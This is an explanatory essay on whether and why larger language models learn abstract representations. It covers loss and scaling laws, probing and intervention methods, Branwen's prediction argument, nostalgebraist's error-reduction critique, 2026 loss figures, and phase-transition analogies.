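# Why larger language models might learn abstract representations of language: the hypotheses and the evidence

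## What an abstract representation is, and how one is detected

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on a very large body of text. For most of that training, its only task is to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The developers don't supply a grammar or a description of the world. Even so, researchers report patterns of activity inside these models that track grammar, causes, the state of a game or the traits of a writer, and some find more of these patterns in larger models. There are several competing explanations, and the disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the words mean, so this section defines the terms first.

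### Next-token prediction and loss

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each token that could come next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers it computes with, so that the token that actually followed would get a slightly higher probability next time.

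The penalty for one prediction is the surprise at the token that came, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 costs about 6.6 bits, in the examples from *Parameter Golf*, a 2026 blog post on a model-building contest. Suppose a model reads "The tiger punched the panther", with each word as one token, and assigns these probabilities:

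| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| tiger | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| punched | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| panther | 1/256 | 8 bits |

The total for the sentence is 30 bits, an average of 6 bits per token. The loss is this average taken over a large sample of text the model did not see in training, and lower is better. If a second model differs only in giving "panther" a probability of 1/16, perhaps because one big cat in a sentence makes another more likely, the sentence's total falls to 26 bits and its average to 5.2.

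Loss is also reported as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 6 bits is a perplexity of 64, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer can use the model's probabilities to store a sentence with a total loss of 30 bits in about 30 bits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Some researchers report bits per byte of text rather than per token. Guessing blindly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte, while the starting model in the contest above had a loss of about 1.22.

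### Three meanings of scale

A "larger" model may have more parameters, or its training may have used more text or more computation, meaning more arithmetic operations. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that computation grows in proportion to parameters times data, because the network runs on every example during training.

Developers also have a reason to raise parameters and data together. A common formula for the loss is

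L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is a floor that more scale does not remove, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reads the two fractions as two bottlenecks. With too few parameters, more text mostly repeats lessons that the model cannot fully represent. With too little text, extra parameters stay undertrained. The sensible way to spend a fixed budget is to stay near the point where neither dominates, and Schaeffer (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, proved that a law in computation alone falls out of the law in parameters and data when developers strike that balance. The inconvenience for anyone studying abstraction is obvious: if an ability improves with computation, the plot does not reveal whether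 the extra parameters or the extra text mattered.

Some experiments compare a larger model with a smaller one trained on more data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both used the same amount of training computation, but Chinchilla had four times as much data.

These relations are smooth, but the returns are small. In the early measurements that *Deep Learning for Physicists* reports, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5 per cent, and halving the loss took about 10,000 times as many parameters. The curves can be regular enough to predict a large model's loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) used much smaller models and the first few measurements from a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to forecast that model's final loss to within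 0.3 per cent, across a roughly 130-fold gap in computation.

Scaling laws are still fits to data, and a developer's models can depart from the earlier trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their horizontal axis is release date, so the trend combines the effects of all three kinds of scale with those of every improvement in method. A smooth loss curve also doesn't rule out abrupt changes, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and a change that affected only a rare kind of token would barely alter it.

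### Two tests for abstraction

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer, or stage of processing. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and a representation is a pattern in them that carries information about the input. This definition is easy to meet, since the activity at the word "tiger" usually carries the information that the word is "tiger". An abstract representation must also stay the same when the wording or the language changes, and the model must use it on new cases.

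"The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event in two grammatical forms. In both, the tiger is what linguists call the agent, the one who punches, and the panther is the patient, the one who is punched. "The panther punched the tiger" has the same form as the first sentence but reverses the roles. A model's activity should be similar for the two active sentences if it mainly reflects grammatical form, and similar for an active sentence and its passive if it mainly reflects the event.

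Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, using 94 sets of sentences and four models of 110 million to 8 billion parameters. In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the sentence with reversed roles than to the passive with the same meaning. Human raters judged the passive to be closer. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify the roles from any subset of the models' activity, using 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions and always testing on constructions that the classifier had not seen. Accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

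In BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, some attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) did separate agent from patient, however, the best with 79 per cent accuracy. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) had earlier found that models' word predictions distinguish the thing given from the person receiving it, consistently across active and passive sentences. So a model can extract roles and reflect them in its output even when its overall activity mostly follows form. Denning and colleagues found that overall activity did not separate roles better in larger models, but their largest model is small by 2026 standards.

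Testing whether a model can apply an abstract representation to new cases requires a different experiment. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models translate sentences of an English-like artificial language into a notation that marks agents and other roles. They trained each model on one vocabulary, trained it further on a second vocabulary with the same grammar, and then tested it on sentence structures that the second round had not covered. Because the vocabulary changed, word combinations memorised in the first round would not help in the second. T5 scored 71.9 per cent with the first round of training and 18.7 per cent without it, while GPT-2 scored 47.9 per cent with it and 8.0 per cent without it.

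In the control condition, the first round kept its words but reversed the order of the notation's rules. T5 then got 16.0 per cent, slightly worse than with no first round. What carried over was therefore closer to grammar than to general practice at translating. The transfer was incomplete, since T5 still failed on more than a quarter of the test sentences after the original first round.

### Probes and features

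The classifier that Denning and colleagues trained on internal activity is a probe. To build one, a researcher records a model's internal activity on many sentences, labels each sentence with the property of interest, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from that activity. Training the probe does not change the model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activity with a cut-off.

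Those weights pick out a direction in the activity. A feature is a direction that corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as past tense or a reference to Paris. Researchers look for directions because single units of the network often respond to several unrelated things. Another common tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds directions without the labels that probes need. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each pattern of activity by adding up a few directions from a large set. Researchers then inspect what each direction responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, counts a direction as a feature only if it also affects what the model does.

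A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. It may pick up a stand-in for the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that only detects which word is present, and scores well because "tiger" is always a noun. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real property is little evidence that the model represents it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to pass this check and more complex ones tend to fail it.

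A probe can even read the right property accurately when the model doesn't use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activity at one of several sentences and asked the model which one. A probe could recover the location even on trials where the model answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. Probes easily read the count from some activity that no longer affected the answer, but recovered little from other activity that did affect it.

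### Interventions

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activity from one run of the model into another. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave models the sentence "the linguist will see the student" followed by "the student will be seen by the", where the correct next word is "linguist". They then ran a second version with "actor" in place of "linguist", and replaced its activity at one layer and one word with activity from the first run. The answer changed from "actor" to "linguist", as it should if the copied activity carries the information the model uses. The swap worked at the occupation word in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late ones.

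This is better evidence than a probe gives, but a model could still get the answer right without representing agents, by copying "linguist", the only occupation that the prompt mentions just once. Zhang and McCoy's probes, which recovered subject, verb and object with high accuracy from models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, have a similar limit. Every sentence they used was active, so the subject was always the agent, and the result does not contradict what Denning and colleagues found. An intervention shows that some activity affects the model's answer, but to show that the activity is abstract, the experiment also has to vary the wording so that shortcuts fail.

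Researchers can also delete information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the approach of removing what a probe reads and then measuring the damage to the model's predictions. If h is the activity and w is the probe's direction, the edited activity is

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which leaves everything in h except its component along w. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on the information. Barez and colleagues warn that no drop proves little, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, and that the deletion may take other information with it.

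A third method, steering, pushes a model's activations along a direction. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared steering with probing in Pythia, a public family of models, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and eight points in training. A probe read the target almost perfectly at every size from the earliest of those points. Pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 cases, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way. The study has one author and uses simple tasks, and in the two largest models the measurement noise exceeded the biggest effect found at any size. The results are a good reason not to assume that a direction a probe can read will also control the model's answer, but they are weaker evidence that the models ignore the information altogether.

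A network can pass both tests of abstraction in a toy setting. In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained a small network to fill in hidden squares on boards containing simple objects. Squares that looked different but had related meanings produced converging activity, the network completed boards it had never seen, and altering the shared activity changed its answers.

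### Checkpoints

Xun's eight points in training were checkpoints, copies of a model that its developers save partway through. Researchers can use checkpoints to test when a representation appears and whether the model starts using it at the same time. Checkpoints also help separate the effects of parameters, text and computation. Across one model's checkpoints, the number of parameters stays fixed while text and computation grow. In a family of models trained on the same text, models of different sizes at a given checkpoint differ in parameters and computation but not in text. Checkpoint files need to be checked, however, because Xun found that one public series of Pythia checkpoints contained files with different labels and identical contents.

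A component's function can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied prompts that name Mary and John and end "John gave a drink to", where the answer should be Mary. Patching at the second "John" showed that this position's effect on the choice between the names reversed as training progressed, from copying the repeated name to suppressing it. Function can also differ with model size. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), switching off units associated with agents hurt the smaller of the four very small models tested and improved the larger ones. A component found in one model therefore may not do the same thing in a larger one.

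### Four accounts

Four explanations are on offer for why larger models might have more abstract representations.

- The prediction account holds that models learn abstract structure because they need it to lower the loss further.
- The threshold account holds that abstract structure appears when enough parts are present and connected. Its usual comparison is a phase transition, an abrupt change in the overall state of a system as one quantity varies smoothly, like water freezing.
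- The accumulation account holds that larger models have room for more and rarer skills and features, which add up gradually.
- The error-reduction account holds that larger models make fewer mistakes without gaining a new kind of structure.

Some of these hypotheses can be true together. The prediction account offers a reason why abstract structure would form but doesn't predict when, so it fits with either a threshold or slow accumulation. Many researchers use "emergence" for any sudden jump in a test score, which blurs the difference between whether such structure forms and how suddenly it does. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) would reserve the word for successful performance that comes with new, compressed internal representations. That definition would exclude a jump in test scores without such representations, but it doesn't require abrupt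 change, so an abstract representation that formed slowly could count as emergent.

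## The argument that better prediction requires deeper structure

The best-known statement of the prediction account is Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text from the internet, yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Branwen explains these abilities by arguing that people writing on any subject rely on logic, cause and effect and a shared history, and leave most of this unstated. A model can lower its loss for a while by learning spelling and common phrases, but after that it can fix most of its remaining errors only by learning what the writers left out.

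### From letter frequencies to other minds

The essay follows an imaginary model through training and gives a rough loss for each stage, in bits per character.

| Loss | What the model has picked up by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, along with punctuation and plurals |
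| under 3 | Which words keep company, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough syntax for most sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and imitations of genres; samples sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Whatever people use when they predict text |

The early stages go quickly because every line of text contains evidence for them. Vocabulary takes longer because there are many thousands of words, and a particular word may not appear in a dozen samples. After that, each further 0.1 bit of improvement is harder to achieve than the last. At around 2 bits, older programs that count short runs of words fall behind. They can store larger chunks of the training text, but they can't reliably close a bracket or a quotation.

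Branwen argues that more or less everything else fills the last gap. A model loses bits when it predicts that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or fails to account for a character's death. It also loses them when it fails to track a dozen people scheming against one another at a dinner party, which would take some model of other minds. Branwen compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone handles nearly all everyday actions equally well, and people differ mainly in a few rare choices, one of which can put someone in jail. A small average improvement matters a great deal if it affects those choices.

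The order of the stages is more trustworthy than the numbers. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, which cites a result of 1.46 bits per character from a 1996 program that only counts runs of letters. Such a program has little or no grammar, yet its result is well below the 2 bits at which sentences are supposed to start making sense. The human figure is also imprecise. It comes from Claude Shannon, who in 1951 asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

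### What a wrong pronoun costs

One of Branwen's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random gives each a probability of 1/2 and pays 1 bit of surprise. A model that is certain of "she" pays nothing. The sentence has 73 characters, so if the two models are otherwise equal, the difference in loss is

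1 bit / 73 characters ≈ 0.014 bits per character

which agrees with Branwen's figure of under 0.02. No human reader would miss the error, and it barely moves the average.

A model can also eliminate most of that bit of loss without understanding much. If it has learned only that names ending in "-elle" tend to go with "she", and gives "she" a probability of 0.9, its loss on that word is 0.15 bits, or 0.002 bits per character. A better grasp of the sentence could reduce the loss by at most that much. For contradictions that lie many sentences apart, Branwen estimates the possible reduction at under 0.0001 bits per character, or less than one bit over several pages of text.

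Such errors add little to the average loss because the occasions for them are rare. When one occurs, it adds a full bit to the loss at the pronoun, and training corrects it as strongly as any other error of that size. But the model needs enough text and enough spare parameters for these rare corrections to add up to something general.

It is also hard to tell from a loss curve what a model has learned, because an improvement of 0.014 bits could come from mastering pronouns or from guessing the spelling of place names slightly better.

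### Memorising sums and learning to add

Branwen argues that a model would run out of storage if it lowered its loss only by storing examples, which requires no abstract structure. A table of the sums of every pair of numbers with up to three digits has a million entries (1,000 × 1,000). For numbers with up to six digits, it has a trillion. At 21 bits per answer, the larger table would fill about 2.6 terabytes, several times the 500 to 800 gigabytes that Branwen gives for the whole of GPT-3. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

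Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. A table for numbers of up to two digits has only 10,000 entries, so it would take less space than the procedure, and a model that sees little arithmetic should memorise the sums. Branwen pictures a large network as containing many candidate solutions at once. Those that rely on memorisation or superficial cues are the quickest to learn, and they dominate early in training. But they have to grow as the number of examples increases, while a solution that uses the rule does not, so addition itself eventually becomes the simplest solution that predicts the sums. Branwen suggests that this change might be a phase transition, so the essay is also a source for the threshold account.

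The comparison proves that the rule beats a complete table of sums, but a model doesn't need a complete table. No collection of text contains a million million sums, and nothing forces a model to get all of them right. Common sums like 2 + 2 take little space to store, and missing rare ones adds little to the total prediction error. A model can also use partial rules. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough sense of size gives the first digit most of the time. A model with those two tricks saves a good part of the available bits without ever carrying. Whether the full rule beats a partial table with some tricks depends on how often sums appear in the text, how long they are, and how much room the model has, and the argument doesn't establish any of these.

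### Compression and understanding

A more general version of the same idea rests on the link between prediction and compression. According to *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), the belief that compression and intelligence are closely connected, perhaps even the same thing, dates back to at least 1998. For example, someone who knows the law of a planet's orbit can replace a book listing its position on every night for a century with that law and a few starting values. On this view, the shortest description of a text consists of the regularities behind it plus whatever is truly random, and understanding the text means holding those regularities in a form that can regenerate it.

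The usual reply is that a compressed result is different from the ability to compress. A page stating the orbital law can't discover other laws, and a ZIP file can't compress other files. If training finds the regularities in human writing, then perhaps we should attribute the intelligence to the training procedure, and the finished model is only its output.

The reply is half right. A trained model can compress text it has never seen, which a ZIP file cannot do, so it does more than store a result. But it does this mostly by applying regularities already found in training, not by finding new ones. The best candidate for finding new ones is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The paper that introduced GPT-3 deliberately left open whether the model learns such a task on the spot or recognises one it met in training.

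The parameters aren't a short description of the training text, since GPT-3's take up hundreds of gigabytes and, by Branwen's account, the text would fit on a laptop. Another way of counting avoids this problem. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them identically as the text arrives. Neither has to transmit any parameters, and the message's length is the sum of the losses during training. By that count the compressor is the network together with its training, and it compresses well if it learns early. This weakens the argument that the finished model is intelligent because of its compression alone. It does little damage to the prediction account, which only needs the regularities to end up inside the model.

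Language models that compress text better also tend to perform better on benchmarks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* plotted the average benchmark scores of a range of models against their bits per character and found that the points lie close to a straight line. We would expect this result whether models with lower loss have learned deeper structure or only make fewer mistakes.

### How much ability does each step buy?

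Branwen doubted the argument, calling it a magic trick and "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". Theorists have invented several algorithms that would solve every problem given a computer larger than the universe, and Branwen thought prediction might be another. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists, or models might have kept learning facts and phrases without ever learning anything abstract. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind.

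This argument did not persuade the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft published with a warning that nostalgebraist no longer stood by all of it. nostalgebraist accepted most of the argument, agreeing that more computation and text will keep lowering the loss, and that it may reach the floor where only true randomness is left. nostalgebraist also agreed that a model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because the text it has to predict includes textbooks on advanced geometry and debates between leading economists.

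The argument doesn't establish how quickly ability improves with scale. It is important if a model gets noticeably smarter with each tenfold increase in scale, but irrelevant, though still true, if that takes a hundred tenfold increases. In the worst case, most of the interesting abilities appear only when the loss is almost at its floor, and the remaining difference is too small for researchers to distinguish from sampling noise. The pronoun example makes this less far-fetched than it sounds.

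The enthusiasts' one piece of evidence about how much models improve as loss falls was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2. Branwen estimated that the loss had halved between the two, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but part of that drop comes from mixing units. The first figure is in bits per token, while the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms and is about 2.5 in bits. The loss therefore fell by about a quarter. If that smaller drop produced everything that impressed people about GPT-3, the enthusiasts' case is stronger, because each bit of reduction brought more improvement.

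The same conversion suggests that human-level loss doesn't guarantee human-level understanding, which is a problem for the last step of Branwen's argument. English text has roughly four characters to a token, so GPT-3's 2.5 bits per token is about 0.6 bits per character, already slightly better than the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. The texts differ and the comparison is rough, but GPT-3 was obviously much worse than a person at reasoning about ordinary situations. It probably made up for missing judgement with a far better memory for names, phrases and formats than any human has.

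nostalgebraist went after the GPT-3 evidence itself. Researchers had mostly tested the model with prompts, and a prompt doesn't give a language model a reason to display what it can do. The model's task is to continue the text, including text by people who are confused or wrong, so part of predicting well is making the mistakes that the writer would make. That biases estimates of ability downwards. Comparisons between sizes have the opposite bias. A larger model is better at guessing which task the prompt has in mind, and observers credit the improvement to the task. nostalgebraist cites experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, which suggest that extra examples in a prompt help mainly by making the task clear, and that a clear enough prompt does as well with none.

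In the essay, nostalgebraist prefers to test a model by training it a little further on the task, so that doing the task well lowers the loss. After researchers trained BERT-Large this way, it did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper, despite being 500 times smaller. So either GPT-3 could do far more than it did when prompted, or its extra size had added very little. nostalgebraist did not know which. An addendum mentions a later technique that made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size, which suggests that prompting had understated their abilities. The comparison with BERT-Large weakens the claim that scale had already added a lot of ability, but it doesn't show that the effect of scale is small.

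The loss function also gives a reason to expect gradual gains. A one-bit improvement in predicting a comma lowers the loss as much as a one-bit improvement in predicting the last step of a proof. Training rewards better prediction of everything in the text, with no bonus for completing an ability, so a model should get a little better at many things at once. nostalgebraist also tried the idea on lists of presidents.

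This leads to nostalgebraist's error-reduction account, in which most of the advance over earlier methods had already happened in the smallest models of the new type, such as the smallest GPT-2, and scaling them up mainly "de-noised" what they could already do. A small model might continue a pattern correctly one time in three and a large one nearly every time, using the same mechanism. On this view, whatever understanding large models have was mostly present in the small ones, which differs from the common criticism that large models only imitate understanding.

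### How the forecast has fared

The draft predicted that larger language models would automate the routine language tasks people could already imagine giving to GPT-3, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. It also predicted that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and that little would come of it.

The prediction about reasoning was wrong. OpenAI says one of its models, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, perhaps the purest case of abstract reasoning, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

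It is less clear whether the reason behind the prediction was wrong, because developers have not improved their models only by training larger ones to predict text. After that first stage of training, they add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of accurate predictions. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's base models, which have not yet had this later training, had nearly the same loss at GPT-4 and at GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in between must have come from something else. nostalgebraist's later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* is consistent with this. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.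 nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, and that the two companies adopted it at different times.

I doubt the 2021 essay gains much from the argument that bigger predictors mattered less than enthusiasts expected. Reinforcement learning builds on what the base model already contains, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pre-training as supplying knowledge and the later stages as giving access to it. If that is right, the base models of 2023 contained the basis for a good deal of reasoning that prompts did not bring out. The essay acknowledged that GPT-3 might have hidden abilities of this kind, but did not account for them in its forecast.

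### The loss figures of 2026

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their losses, so until November 2026 outsiders could not check how loss and ability had changed together in those models. Then Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released loss figures for the company's base models to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits on loss for safety. The figures are averages per token on a sample of OpenAI's own code. They use natural logarithms, so multiplying them by 1.44 converts them to bits.

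| | Log-perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 |

On this sample, GPT-3.5's prediction loss is a third of a bit per token higher than that of a model that does original mathematics. This appears to support Branwen's claim that the last bits are the deepest. But reinforcement learning also improved a lot between the two models, and nobody knows how much of the difference in ability comes from better prediction.

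Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Their estimate of a sevenfold acceleration depends on the fit, and other reasonable choices give anything from fourfold to tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. If ability simply followed loss, measures of ability should have started improving faster at about the same time, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own measure did.

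METR staff offered a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they use a long stretch of their own output, such as reasoning before an answer. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss, and OpenAI's models have combined this kind of progress with reductions in loss in different proportions at different times. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic brought big gains in ability and almost no change in loss, as Techkoll reports from the same piece. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies measure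 loss on different text, so their numbers aren't comparable.

The OpenAI curve may be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the company did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary is about twice as large as GPT-4's. Larger vocabularies tend to have longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected curve would understate progress in the years when it looks flat. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small. Another complaint is that recent models train on more code, which would make their progress look larger on a test made of code.

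Ivanov (2026) could check that last complaint on models with public parameters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The study covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. It measures each base model's loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and corrects the losses for differences in tokens. The three losses rose and fell together, and the choice among them hardly affected the results. A formula using only the base model's loss and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in Epoch scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall.

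Loss predicts ability well among models from the same period, but poorly across several years. It has never predicted which ability comes next. Branwen asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do at its loss, and knew of nobody who had. When OpenAI's figures came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint about every ability on the chart.

### Structure should follow loss

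According to the prediction account, low loss requires deeper structure, but a capable model need not have low loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Gains from reinforcement learning at a constant loss are therefore consistent with the account. Because such gains are possible, tests of the account should use base models, or at least models with the same later training.

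If this argument is right, size should matter among base models only through its effect on loss. A small model may use up its parameters on vocabulary and have none left for subtler patterns, which keeps its loss high. But a small model that reaches the same loss as a large one, because it trained on more or better text, should learn much the same abstract structure. Comparing Chinchilla with the larger Gopher could help test this. Within a single training run, structure should appear as the loss falls, even though the number of parameters stays fixed. It should appear earliest where it reduces the loss most, on common patterns that simple heuristics don't cover. If experimenters rearrange the training text so that a rule no longer helps predict it, models of any size should fail to learn the rule.

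Average loss is not specific enough for some of these tests. Two models can have the same average while one is better at predicting pronouns and the other at predicting place names, so the comparison should use the loss on words where the structure would help, such as the pronoun after "Janelle". Benchmark scores can't separate the prediction account from the error-reduction account either, because under both accounts scores should improve as loss falls. Researchers have to look inside the models to see whether a small one has a weaker version of what the large one has or something different in kind. Theorists have also tried to prove that good prediction requires a model of causes, at least under certain conditions. The strongest evidence against the prediction account would be a pair of base models that predict the relevant words equally well, where only the larger one has the abstract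 representation.

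## Phase transitions and connected transistors

Unlike the prediction account, the threshold account includes a claim about timing, the claim that abstract structure appears over a narrow range of model size or training. People usually explain this by comparing a language model to freezing water or to an electronic circuit. The comparisons differ because water freezes without anyone arranging its molecules, while a circuit works only if its parts are in the right places.

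### More is different

The slogan comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. Anderson illustrated this with a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and the nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it turns inside out a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and chemists had not observed it turning inside out at any measurable rate. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and those that living things make all spiral the same way and never flip.

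The same laws govern all four, yet sugar has a fixed handedness and ammonia has no fixed orientation. The change does not happen at any particular size. Anderson says that transitions become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so the essay better supports the claim that large things differ in kind from small ones than the claim that the difference appears abruptly.

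In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt borrowed Anderson's phrase to argue that future AI systems would differ in kind from existing ones. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. Uranium is a sharp case, since a chain reaction starts only above a critical mass. Specialisation in an economy is gradual. A band of hunter-gatherers can't support a smith or an architect, but there is no exact population at which a society becomes able to.

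Steinhardt did not always keep to this distinction. The essay gives four examples from AI and later calls all of them phase transitions, including the rise of machine learning as computer storage became cheaper, which took a decade or more. A sharper case is GPT-3's translation with a few examples in the prompt, which improved from 5 to 25 points on a standard scale between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. Steinhardt also collected cases from biology, physics and economics, and concluded that we should expect emergence by default in machine learning. But the collection doesn't count the cases where an increase in quantity brought no qualitative change, so it can't show how common emergence is.

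*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) looked for sharp jumps, where performance on a task stays near random up to "a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rises well above random. Researchers dispute whether such jumps come from the models or from how the tests are scored.

### The quantity that varies and the quantity that jumps

In a phase transition, varying one quantity, such as temperature, abruptly changes a measurement of the whole system called the order parameter. In a piece of iron, for example, each atom acts as a tiny magnet. When the iron is hot, the atoms point in all directions and their magnetism cancels out. Below a critical temperature, neighbouring atoms align one another and the iron becomes magnetic. The order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms are aligned.

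*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) lists other order parameters, including the density of a boiling fluid and the size of a connected cluster in a network. Some order parameters jump. Others rise continuously from zero, with a sharp corner where the rise begins. Physicists count both kinds of change as phase transitions.

Strictly speaking, neither kind of transition can happen in a finite system. The atoms in a magnet can point up or down in many combinations, and the probability of each combination depends smoothly on the temperature. The magnetisation is an average over these combinations, so if their number is finite, it also changes smoothly, though the change may be very steep. Only an infinite sum can produce a true corner or jump. Kadanoff recounts that physicists at a meeting in 1937 could not agree on whether a sum over combinations could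 explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

The curve gets steeper as the number of atoms grows. A spoonful of water has around 10²³ molecules, so nobody can tell its freezing from a true jump. The largest language models have trillions of parameters, but nobody knows whether parameters are the right things to count.

It is also unclear which quantity to vary. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* shows similar curves whether it plots performance against parameters or against training computation, because developers had raised the two roughly together. The quantity that jumps is usually a test score. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) points out that researchers still struggle to agree on measures that show a clear discontinuity in language models. Finding the right order parameter can be difficult in physics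 too, and has sometimes earned a Nobel Prize.

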